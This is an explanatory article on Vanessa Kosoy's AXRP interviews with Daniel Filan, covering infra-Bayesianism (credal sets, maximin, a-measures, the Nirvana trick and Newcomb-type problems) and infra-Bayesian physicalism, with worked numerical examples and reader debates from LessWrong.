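# Vanessa Kosoy's AXRP interviews on infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism

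## The two interviews and the case for sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it and began publishing it in August 2020 as a series of long posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss work in progress. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the researcher Abram Demski described the aim as making it "easier (ie, possible) to prove safety-relevant theorems". The posts are difficult, and Kosoy has explained them in two interviews with Daniel Filan.

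Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk (existential risk) Research Podcast, and launched it in December 2020 to talk with researchers about their papers and how the work might lower the chance that AI permanently curtails humanity's future. Kosoy worked in software engineering for more than fifteen years before coming to AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people want. She was a research associate at MIRI during both interviews.

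In episode 5, released on 10 March 2021, Filan asked Kosoy about the original series, whose opening post is dated 26 August 2020 on the LessWrong topic page *Infra-Bayesianism*. Episode 14, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, came out on 5 April 2022. It covered a November 2021 post, "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction", in which Kosoy and Appel extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. Filan began that episode by returning to the basics, and it contains some of Kosoy's best arguments for the original theory.

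### When every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy works on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program takes an action, receives an observation and perhaps a reward, and tries to collect more reward over many rounds. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies the probability of every possible next observation, given everything that has happened so far. The learner also has a prior, which is a weight on each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

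If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, by a result called the merging of opinions theorem. If none of them is true, Kosoy told Filan, there are in general no guarantees. This situation is called non-realizability, and she said that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning had assumed it away. Some guarantees still hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She thought this was a poor assumption, because a physical system settles down when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium, which for the universe as a whole is heat death, and everything interesting happens before then.

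Kosoy said infra-Bayesianism matters for alignment partly because researchers were confused about what it means for a learning system to do well when all its hypotheses are wrong, and she wanted to clear that up. She also wants alignment to be provable in some mathematical model, and a proof that holds only when the AI has a perfect description of its world isn't much use.

Her other reasons all concern agents that have to reason about themselves or about something as clever as they are. An agent can't hold an exact model of itself. If it is told what it is about to do, it may do the opposite, so any such model risks a paradox. The agent also has to work with all of its hypotheses, which takes more computation than any one of them does, so it can't be one of those hypotheses itself. This matters for systems that try to improve themselves and for embedded agents, the subject of *Embedded Agency*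 (2019), which are physically part of the environment they act on.

A similar loop appears with two agents. If A is much more powerful than B, A can have a full model of B among its hypotheses, but A and B usually can't each have a full model of the other. MIRI researchers had found one way around this, a construction called reflective oracles, but Kosoy considered it fragile because the agents have to agree in advance on which oracle to use. She sees the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor sets up the agent's rewards according to what it foresees the agent doing, because an agent that is being predicted can't also predict its predictor.

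### A set in place of a single distribution

The fix starts from imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists had already developed. Kosoy said she had only vaguely heard of it when she had her idea. Each hypothesis becomes a closed convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

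For an event that either happens or doesn't, a distribution is a number between 0 and 1, and a credal set is an interval, such as Kosoy's example of 0.3 to 0.45. An agent with this belief thinks the probability is somewhere in the interval but assigns no weights to the values inside it. This kind of uncertainty, which has no single probability, is called Knightian uncertainty.

The agent still has to act, and for that it uses the maximin rule: it chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest. With C for the credal set, π for a policy and U for utility, the choice is

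π* = argmax over π of [ min over μ in C of E(U | μ, π) ].

Kosoy compared this to having an adversary who selects a distribution out of the set.

Two betting tickets show the effect. The first pays $1 if the event happens, so its expected value is p dollars, or $0.30 in the worst case. The second pays $1 if the event does *not* happen, so its expected value is 1 − p dollars, or $0.55 in the worst case, when p is 0.45. If the first ticket is priced at $0.40 and the second at $0.60, the agent buys neither, because in the worst case it expects to lose ten cents on the first and five cents on the second. An ordinary Bayesian would turn down both only if it believed that p was exactly 0.40, since the first ticket is a bargain at any higher p and the second at any lower p.

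Kosoy used an infinite sequence of bits to show why credal sets help with non-realizability, since intervals are a bit too simple for this. Suppose every even-numbered bit is zero, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could work out. The odd bits might even be uncomputable, like a list of which computer programs halt. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives probability one to zeros in the even places, so it is compatible with any odd bits.

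No single distribution can do this, because each one also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. An agent has limited computing power, so it can only work with distributions of limited computational complexity. A Bayesian agent therefore assigns probability one to the world being computationally simple. Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief", and a false one. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only some aspects of the world to be simple.

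The agent still uses an ordinary prior. It has many credal sets (even bits all zero, even bits all one, each bit related in some fixed way to the next) and assigns a probability to each. To score a policy, it takes the worst case in each set and averages those worst cases using the prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 and to another from 0.6 to 0.7. The ticket that pays if the event happens is then worth half of $0.30 plus half of $0.60, or $0.45. Kosoy pointed out that one can equally well merge the sets first, by picking a point from each and averaging the points with the prior weights. Here that gives one interval from 0.45 to 0.575, so the ticket's worst-case value is again $0.45.

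She said that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. This still requires a form of realizability, because one of the sets has to contain the real world and be narrow enough to be useful. The set of all distributions always contains the real world, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome.

### Why not average over the set?

In 2021 and again a year later, Filan asked what the set adds, since a Bayesian who is unsure which distribution in it is right could put a probability distribution over the whole set and carry on as usual.

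Kosoy replied in Filan's second interview that when the space is infinite-dimensional, it is unclear what averaging over the set would mean. Her main point was that any average turns the set back into one distribution, and then the guarantees cover only environments that match the prior. In the ticket example, averaging evenly over the interval gives a probability of 0.375, so the agent values the second ticket at $0.625 and pays $0.60 for it. If the true probability is 0.45, the ticket is worth only $0.55 and the agent has overpaid.

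To check his understanding, Filan gave his own example, in which someone treats the odd bits as independent fair coin flips when in fact one third of them are ones. Kosoy agreed and added that this mistake can also stop a Bayesian from learning about the even bits, even though they are perfectly regular.

This sounds odd, but a small calculation bears it out. Give a Bayesian two hypotheses with equal prior weight. Under the first, every even bit is zero and each odd bit is a one with probability 0.9. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin flip. In the actual sequence the even bits are all zero and, as in Filan's case, a third of the odd bits are ones. Take the bits in pairs, one odd and one even:

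- If the odd bit is zero, the pair has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second. The odds shift towards the second by a factor of 2.5.
- If the odd bit is one, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.25. The odds shift towards the first by a factor of 3.6.

Zeros turn up twice as often as ones, so over three typical pairs the second hypothesis gains a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 / 3.6, or about 1.74. After thirty pairs it is ahead by roughly 250 to 1. The learner is then nearly certain that the even bits are coin flips, even though all thirty it has seen were zero.

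This learner had a poor list of hypotheses. If the list included a third, on which the even bits are zero and the odd bits are fair coin flips, the learner would easily come to favor it. So Kosoy's point is only that a Bayesian learner can go wrong, and a Bayesian might hope to avoid this with a rich enough prior. The natural candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

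A listener defended this idea in the discussion thread of the *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* watch party, which LessWrong users held online for the first episode. The listener argued that a program that prints zeros in the even places and copies the odd bits from a stored list is simpler than one that stores the whole sequence, so the Solomonoff prior should eventually become confident about the even bits.

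The listener later conceded the point. Suppose the odd bits so far form a patternless list L. Every program that fits the data has to store L, so L adds the same length to each. One such program is "even bits are always zero", and another is "even bits are zero until L runs out, and one after that". The second is barely longer than the first, because it already contains L and can use the end of L as the switching point. The listener had assumed it would be much longer because it has to specify when to switch. However many zeros come in, there is always a program like the second that fits them too.

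Another participant in the same thread, however, thought that Solomonoff could "probably get" this particular case, though not more general relations between bits. The bit sequence therefore illustrates well what happens to a Bayesian with a limited list of hypotheses, but it is weaker evidence against the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy has a separate reason not to fall back on that prior. It is uncomputable, so any real agent would have to use a cut-down version, and justifying that version would require assuming that the world is easy to compute as well as simple, which she thinks is plainly false.

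### Why plan for the worst?

Listeners seem to have found the first episode about as difficult as it was useful. One, a humanities major, paused it at 28 minutes to look up convex sets, and said no AXRP episode had previously made them stop to study something. In the watch-party thread, Filan told the commenter who had raised the doubt about Solomonoff induction that they had been let down by an interviewer who "didn't understand infra-Bayesian learning theory and was too afraid to ask".

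The most careful response came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. "I have finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary", he wrote, and he credited episode 5 for helping him do so. He thought the theory was significant progress, but it bothered him that he could see no reason the theory had to use the maximin rule. The rule is usually defended as risk aversion, but cautious people don't literally plan for the worst case, and as far as Shah could tell, none of the results depended on risk aversion. He suggested that perhaps it only matters to avoid averaging over the set, and that many other rules would work just as well.

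Kosoy answered that she wants guarantees. If the agent's hypotheses are learnable and the true environment fits one of them, then in the long run a maximin agent gets at least the expected utility that this hypothesis guarantees in its worst case. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. An agent that judged tickets by their best case would pay up to $0.45 for the first one, and at that price would lose $0.15 on average if the probability were 0.3. Kosoy also mentioned a then-unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee one might want can be written in infra-Bayesian form. A later post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, also treats performance guarantees in general environments as the main motivation for the theory.

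Shah accepted the point about guarantees, but he noted that on problems with a predictor, such as Newcomb's, a theory with best-case reasoning in place of worst-case reasoning would recommend the same actions. This was conceded in the reply. Success on those problems is therefore no argument for maximin, and the case for it has to rest on the guarantees.

Another reader complained that worst cases are a silly basis for choosing a policy. In the worst case he has a stroke in the next few seconds and dies, and he doesn't plan his day around that. This objection is weaker than Shah's because it mistakes where the agent considers the worst case. Kosoy explained that the agent applies maximin within each hypothesis, then averages across hypotheses in the usual way. One of those hypotheses can set a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that it holds. Very pessimistic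 hypotheses mostly cancel out, because a hypothesis in which the agent dies whatever it does adds the same amount to every policy's score and can't affect which policy scores highest.

Shah also raised a harder case, in which the odd bits come from another agent that can't be modelled exactly but seems to favour ones slightly. A cautious person might place a small bet on a one. An agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet, which seems to waste information. The answer again relied on the prior, which would also include a more informative hypothesis under which some odd bits are predictable. A sensible policy is then to bet occasionally and stop after losing too often. That seems right if the prior does include such a hypothesis.

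*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) revisits another rule for choosing under this sort of uncertainty, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1951. The rule scores each option by a weighted mix of its best and worst cases. With equal weights, the second ticket scores halfway between $0.55 and $0.70, or $0.625, so the agent buys it at $0.60. Kosoy has since argued that Hurwicz's rule can be turned into maximin by using a different prior. She also said that minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available choice, reduces to maximin if the hypotheses are allowed to depend on the utility function. If she is right, maximin is less restrictive than it looks. But these are arguments that maximin can reproduce other rules, and Shah had asked why some rules work and others fail. Kosoy later suggested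 that a rule should at least make certain natural classes of hypotheses learnable, which she called a surprisingly strong requirement.

A participant in the *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* thread had a more traditional worry, the Dutch book. This is a collection of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Classical arguments seem to show that anyone who departs from Bayesian probability can be exploited this way.

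One of the theory's developers replied that it might depend on the particular Dutch book, but that infra-Bayesians often escape because they behave like certain Bayesians. If the agent has random bits that its environment can't predict, maximin is its equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game against the imaginary adversary, whom the developers nickname Murphy. In equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the agent acts like a Bayesian who believes in Murphy's chosen distribution.

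The tickets are an example. At prices of $0.40 and $0.60, Murphy's equilibrium choice is p = 0.40, the one value at which neither ticket is worth more than its price. A Bayesian who believes p = 0.40 has no reason to buy, and neither does the infra-Bayesian. The reply also noted that the equivalence holds in only one direction, since maximin is the stricter rule. The same Bayesian would be just as content to buy the first ticket, but the maximin agent would not, because p might be 0.3.

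Which Bayesian matches the agent depends on the bets offered, however. If the prices change to $0.35 and $0.65, Murphy's choice moves to 0.35. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can ignore this, because it makes a single large decision and some Bayesian matches it on that decision. An agent that takes its bets one at a time, revising its credal set as evidence comes in, isn't guaranteed to match any single Bayesian unless its later choices agree with the policy it would have chosen at the start. The obvious way to revise a credal set is to update each distribution in it separately, but Kosoy told Filan that this makes the later choices stop agreeing with that policy.

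## Updating beliefs and facing a predictor

A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how an agent can abandon its own plan. Omega, a being that can predict everything you do, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. With the figures Kosoy gave Filan, someone who would pay gains $499,950 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), while someone who would refuse gains nothing.

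So before the flip, the better plan is to pay. Suppose the agent's credal set contains one distribution for each prediction Omega might have made, and the coin comes up heads. If the agent updates each distribution separately, it discards what would have happened on tails. Paying now costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, whatever Omega predicted, so the agent refuses. This makes it dynamically inconsistent, since a dynamically consistent agent, after learning something, still wants to do what it had planned to do in that case.

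Kosoy pointed out that classical decision theories also recommend refusing. Before the flip, an agent that follows them would commit to paying, but it needs some outside means of binding itself. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, because it uses the policy that looked best before any observation. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully formalized UDT before infra-Bayesianism.

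The trouble can arise without a predictor. In an example of Kosoy and Appel's, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It might be in either of two environments:

- In the first, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

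The maximin plan is to always say "tails", because that earns at least 0.5 on average, while matching the coin could earn as little as 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and updates each environment separately, either answer might earn 0 or 1, so the agent is now indifferent between them.

An agent could avoid all this by fixing its whole policy at the start and never updating. Kosoy wanted an update rule that leads to the same actions.

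### What the agent has to remember

In the rule she and Appel developed, the members of the set are a-measures (the "a" is for "affine"). An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, together with a constant b, and it values a utility function U at

λ · E(U | μ) + b.

After an update, λ records the probability that this member of the set assigned to the evidence. The constant b records the expected utility from the branches that didn't happen, weighted by their probability.

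Both parts matter. Suppose a set contains two distributions, A and B, and the agent observes evidence to which A gave a probability of 50% and B only 1%. Under either distribution, the agent would have expected a utility of 0.6 if the evidence had not appeared. It can now choose action 1, which yields 0.5 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right, or action 2, which yields 0.1 if A is right and 0.9 if B is right.

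| What the agent keeps | Worst case of action 1 | Worst case of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither scale nor constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scale only | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Scale and constant | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If the agent keeps neither, it is indifferent, even though A predicted the evidence fifty times better than B. Adding only the scale makes things worse. B's values shrink to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and because the maximin rule ranks each action by its smallest value, B now determines the choice despite predicting badly, and the agent picks action 2.

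Adding the constant, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for B, corrects this. Action 1 is then worth 0.55 under A and 0.595 under B, while action 2 is worth 0.35 under A and 0.603 under B. The agent picks action 1, and B hardly affects the decision because its two values differ by only 0.008.

The agent would have calculated these same numbers beforehand for the plans "if this evidence turns up, take action 1" and "if it turns up, take action 2", so the later choice can't conflict with the earlier one. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the original technical posts, states this as a general theorem and leaves the proof to a companion post.

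The drawback is that an agent's new beliefs depend on its utility function and on what it would have done in other circumstances, neither of which Bayes' rule requires. According to the post, the exact rule is a theoretical ideal, because real agents don't know their entire policy for situations they never reached.

One reader of the original posts asked why the earlier self's preference should prevail. Perhaps the later self, who no longer minds which answer it gives, is right. A developer replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. Guarantees about learning are measured from the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay faithful to it. The developer allowed an exception for an agent that has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its current reasoning. I think this exception is right, because dynamic consistency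 is attractive only to someone who endorses the starting point.

Kosoy prefers to describe the same objects as functions that assign values to payoffs. A probability distribution assigns each payoff its expected value. This function is linear, so the value of a half-and-half mix of two payoffs is exactly the average of their separate values. An infra-distribution is a function of the same kind, but concave, so the value of a mix can be higher than the average but never lower. It is also monotonic, which means that raising a payoff never lowers its value. The two betting tickets show the concavity, since their worst-case values average $0.425, but half of each ticket pays $0.50 whatever happens.

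In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy admitted that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule. They had expressed it as partial orders over policies. She still considered the mathematical language of a-measures and concave functionals new, along with the link to reinforcement learning and the use of the theory on problems with predictors.

### Newcomb's problem and infinite utility

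The best known of these is Newcomb's problem. Omega offers you two boxes, and you may take the first alone or both. The second contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. Evidential decision theory, which favors the action that would be the best news, recommends taking one. But it also recommends paying in XOR blackmail, which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through with numbers. Your house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether it is infested, and can predict you, sends a letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and you will pay him $1,000,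 or there are termites and you won't pay. Paying is good news about the termites but does nothing to remove them. People who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000.

Kosoy wants an agent that does well in all these cases. But a hypothesis in reinforcement learning describes what the agent observes after each action, and cannot express "Omega knows what I will do". She gets around this with the Nirvana trick, which lets Omega predict anything. The credal set includes an environment for every possible prediction, and if the agent's action ever proves the prediction wrong, the agent goes to an imaginary state of infinite utility.

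| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Omega predicted one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Omega predicted both | Infinite | $1,000 |
| **Worst case** | **$1,000,000** | **$1,000** |

The agent takes one box. Without the trick, the infinite entries would be $1,001,000 at the top right and $0 at the bottom left. The worst cases would then be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both. Nothing the agent sees can contradict the infinite entries, because Omega never gets a prediction wrong.

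The trick and the update rule also solve counterfactual mugging. After heads, the agent has two a-measures, each with a scale of one half. If Omega predicted that the agent would pay, the constant is $500,000, paying is worth $499,950, and refusing is worth infinity. If Omega predicted that it would refuse, the constant is zero, refusing is worth zero, and paying is worth infinity. The worst case is $499,950 for paying and zero for refusing, so the agent pays, as it had planned.

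Infinite utility seemed like "kind of a hack" to Filan, and Kosoy said she had first introduced it ad hoc. She and Appel then noticed that it follows from allowing credal sets to be empty. An empty set means that no distribution fits, so the event is impossible. Removing members from a set never lowers its minimum, and by convention the minimum of an empty set is infinity. A maximin agent therefore assigns infinite utility to an impossible event. Filan agreed that this was a more natural way to express impossibility.

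That is a good answer to the charge that the trick is arbitrary. The infinity was still awkward to work with, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* reports "weird minor issues all over the place". The post also considers a milder version, in which a wrong prediction earns the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version is mathematically tidier, but the reward may be too small to matter if the agent is unlikely to expose the mistake, or would do so only in the distant future.

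The trick also works in reverse, which is the basis for Shah's point that best-case reasoning recommends the same actions. If minus infinity replaces infinity in the table and the agent judges each action by its best case, the best cases are again $1,000,000 and $1,000, so it takes one box. The sign of the infinity has to match the rule. With minus infinity, a worst-case agent would value every action at minus infinity and have no reason to prefer one. In the original table, an agent that averaged over predictions would get an infinite value for both actions. The trick requires a rule that ignores the wrong predictions, and worst-case reasoning is only one way to do that.

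### When the mistake stays hidden

Filan's hardest objection was the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, but now the agent can see inside before choosing. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to do exactly that, and a UDT agent leaves with $1,000,000. The Nirvana trick fails here:

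1. The agent plans to take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if B is empty.
2. Its credal set includes an environment in which Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both boxes on seeing B full.
3. In that environment, Omega leaves B empty.
4. The agent sees the empty box, takes both, and gets $1,000.
5. Omega's mistake was about what the agent would do with a full box. The agent never sees one, so it never proves Omega wrong and never reaches infinite utility.

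The worst case for this plan is $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better plan.

The trick works if the prediction is about the empty box. Suppose Omega leaves B empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes after seeing that B is empty. If the agent plans to take only B in that case, Omega can't leave B empty without making a wrong prediction. So B must be full, and the agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

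Kosoy and Appel call the dividing line pseudo-causality, which means that outcomes must not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines this precisely: there must be an optimal policy that stays optimal under any change that affects only situations the changed policy never reaches. The full-box version fails this condition because of the policy of always taking both boxes. That policy differs from the best one only when B is full, which never happens to an agent that always takes both, yet it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

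The original technical post gives a more intuitive description. The theory can handle an agent that makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, such as one that refuses the blackmailer, but not an agent that makes a good situation worse to bring it about, such as one that passes up the extra $1,000 so that box B will be full.

Kosoy suggested to Filan that pseudo-causality might be a reasonable fairness condition. Every decision theory needs such a condition, because Omega could punish agents for using that theory. Defenders of causal decision theory had used this point to excuse its result in Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at MIRI, replied that the problem is fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on its reasoning. Under Kosoy's condition, a fair environment can punish an agent for what it will do later, or would have done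 had a coin landed differently, but not for what it would do in a case that has no chance of happening.

She wasn't sure this was good enough, and there is reason to doubt it. In the transparent version too, Omega doesn't care how agents reason, and those disposed to take only the full box reliably get rich. Calling the problem unfair because the theory can't solve it seems a little self-serving.

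### Two repairs

Kosoy also described two ways to make the theory succeed on the problem, and called both "a little hacky". The first assigns an infinitesimal probability, rather than zero, to situations that never happen. Omega's mistake about the full box then has an infinitesimal chance of being revealed, which is enough for the worst-case rule to exclude it. This approach makes the mathematics much more complicated.

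The second repair is to add noise. If Omega sometimes fills box B at random, the agent has a chance of seeing it full and disproving a wrong prediction. Any positive chance of infinite utility has infinite expected value, so any amount of noise above zero prevents the failure.

Although an agent can't make Omega noisy, it can add noise to its own choices by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. Filan didn't see how this would help. If Omega expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves B empty, the agent still never sees B full. And if the agent intends to take one box but slips and takes both, the slip seems to confirm Omega's prediction.

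In Kosoy's answer, Omega predicts the agent's *intended* action. A biased coin then decides whether the agent will slip, and Omega fills box B or leaves it empty according to the resulting action. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent intends to take both boxes. If the coin calls for a slip, Omega expects the agent to take only B, so it fills B. The agent sees a full box and intends to take B alone, which shows that the prediction about its intention was wrong, even though the slip makes it take both. Filan said that this made sense. His objection holds if the noise affects only the agent's action, but Kosoy's answer works because the coin also affects what is in the box.

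Kosoy thought exploration might justify the noise, since learning algorithms often have to try random actions anyway, but she saw no deep philosophical reason for it. The problem may not matter much in practice, since human predictors make mistakes. One commenter on the original posts recalled seeing someone at a math camp face a transparent Newcomb problem with a human predictor.

The later paper *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows that, with enough rounds, noise leads the agent to prefer the better plan without infinite rewards. In a single round, the agent still has no reason to prefer it. As the rounds add up, a wrong prediction becomes more likely to be exposed. If Omega fills the box at random 1% of the time, the chance of getting through 500 rounds without exposing the mistake is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

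Kosoy told Filan she didn't think infra-Bayesianism would handle any other problems of this kind badly. A later commenter on LessWrong, apparently Filan, was less confident. The commenter suggested that a theory limited to pseudo-causal problems is about "the statistics of environments rather than their internals", and that progress on the transparent version would require the right account of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows).

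Kosoy disagreed, replying that the hypotheses have the same structure as the problems they describe, so the amount of experience an agent needs should depend on how complex the problem really is. An agent that treated its environment as a black box and learned by trial and error would need far more. The commenter accepted that "statistics" might be the wrong word, but still thought the theory was about which actions look good across a distribution, not what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy granted that this was partly true, because an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn.

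### Converting at 40

Near the end of the interview, Filan asked whether someone who becomes an infra-Bayesian in middle age should plan for the worst case as seen from birth, from the day they converted, or from the day they first heard of the theory.

Kosoy hadn't considered this before. Her instinct was that the convert should choose the policy that is best judged from birth, treating whatever they did before converting as a fixed constraint. This fits the update rule, which accounts for how the agent behaved earlier and what it would have done had things gone differently. The constant b therefore reflects the convert's old habits, even foolish ones, and the rule finds the best way to continue from them.

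Filan then asked whether someone who converts at 40 could be guaranteed the best result still possible after their "old, foolish ways". Kosoy thought so, with the usual limitation that guarantees about learning assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Converting can't undo something irreversible the person did at 30, but afterwards they should have the same guarantees as any other learner.

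## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: how an agent finds itself in the world

The agent in Newcomb's problem is still modeled as separate from its world. It sends actions in and gets observations back, but nothing in the model represents the computer it runs on. Kosoy calls this a Cartesian agent. It cannot describe its own creation, or what happens if someone modifies or destroys it. Naturalized induction, a name she credits to MIRI, is the problem of how an agent can learn and reason as part of the world it is studying.

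### The towel on the camera

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict what it will observe. The laws of physics describe particles or quantum fields, not the brightness of each pixel in the agent's camera, so the agent also needs bridge rules, which translate a physical description of the world into its own observations. Physicists like their theories simple, but Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that the translation from quantum fields to a camera image is "monstrous".

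That is awkward for an agent whose prior favors simple hypotheses. An ideal predictor that needs a kilobyte of bridge rules should make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes while it learns them, but Kosoy and Appel argued that an agent that has to act can make far more. If it gets a reward only for entering the right 20-bit password, it may need around a million tries.

A different problem arises if someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might suppose that ordinary physics holds except when all the pixels are black, when the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. In physical terms this exception is extremely complicated, because the laws of nature would have to single out one particular camera. But to a Cartesian agent, "all pixels are black" is a very simple event. If the exception takes ten extra bits to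 describe, a simplicity prior makes this hypothesis only about a thousand times less likely than ordinary physics, and nothing the agent saw before the towel landed counts against it.

Cartesian agents also can't make use of theories about their own origins. Evolution explains why people exist, which counts in its favor. People can then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to overused antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so explaining that existence doesn't count in a theory's favor.

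Kosoy's solution is to state every hypothesis from a bird's-eye view and have the agent search for itself inside it.

### Which programs is the universe running?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. The physical part covers the whole history of the universe, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, and the computational part covers the output of every program. Kosoy calls a complete list of outputs a "computational universe". Most of these lists are wrong. In some, for example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 42. The agent has to consider wrong lists because it can't run every program to find the right one.

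Filan's example of an unknown output was a program that checks whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Nobody knew the answer in 2022, but the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the conjecture in November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Kosoy pointed out that no program could settle the conjecture just by checking cases, because there are infinitely many. Programs that run forever aren't a problem for the theory, because the model assigns them an output that nothing the agent sees can contradict.

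If you run a program on your computer, the number on the screen will match the program's output, whatever that turns out to be. Kosoy and Appel use such links between physics and computation to work out which programs a universe is running, with an operation they call the bridge transform. The idea is that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

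Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a broad notion of what it means for the universe to run a computation. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an April 2025 post that revises the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe runs this computation if anyone has ever entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The agent can now look for itself in a universe because it knows its own source code, which takes everything it has seen and done so far and returns its next action. If a universe runs that code with a particular input, the agent exists in that universe and observes that input. In Kosoy's example, an agent in a red room will lift either its left or its right hand. If the universe would look different depending on which hand it lifts, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

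There are also cases in between. Suppose the universe has two possible physical states, A and B, with these probabilities:

| Output on seeing a red room | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Left hand | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right hand | 0.2 | 0.8 |

State A has a probability of at least 0.2 whichever hand the agent lifts, and so does state B. This overlap of 0.4 doesn't depend on the output. The remaining 0.6 does, so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.6. Statisticians call this number the total variation distance between the two rows:

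½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel's formal definition gives the same answer. It labels each portion of probability with the outputs that physics leaves open. The label {left} means that the program has run and returned "left", while {left, right} means that physics leaves both outputs open. Wherever the label is {left, right}, swapping one output for the other must give probabilities that the hypothesis still allows.

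Suppose the output is "left", so state A has a probability of 0.8 and state B has 0.2. Only 0.2 of state A's probability can have the label {left, right}, because A could have at most 0.2 if the output were "right". All of state B's 0.2 can have that label, because B could have up to 0.8 if the output were "right". So at most 0.4 of the total probability can have the label {left, right}, and at least 0.6 must have the label {left}.

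The chance that the program runs is at least 0.6 and could be as high as 1, because the definition doesn't require any of the probability to be unsettled.

The calculation also depends on Knightian uncertainty about which hand the agent will lift. If the agent gave "left" a fixed probability of 50%, any swap would change that probability and so would be inconsistent with the hypothesis. No output could then be unsettled, and every program would count as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore couldn't build the theory on ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

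### Copies, paperclips and simulated worlds

Filan noticed that this test doesn't depend on how many copies of the agent there are. Some philosophers think that if one universe contains ten people exactly like you and another contains only one, you are ten times as likely to be in the first. Kosoy replied that the number of copies isn't well defined for a physicalist agent.

She asked him to imagine an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which looks like two copies. She then asked him to imagine the servers side by side, and finally a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say where two copies become one. And if duplicated bytes count as a second copy, a computer with thicker wires might also contain more of the AI.

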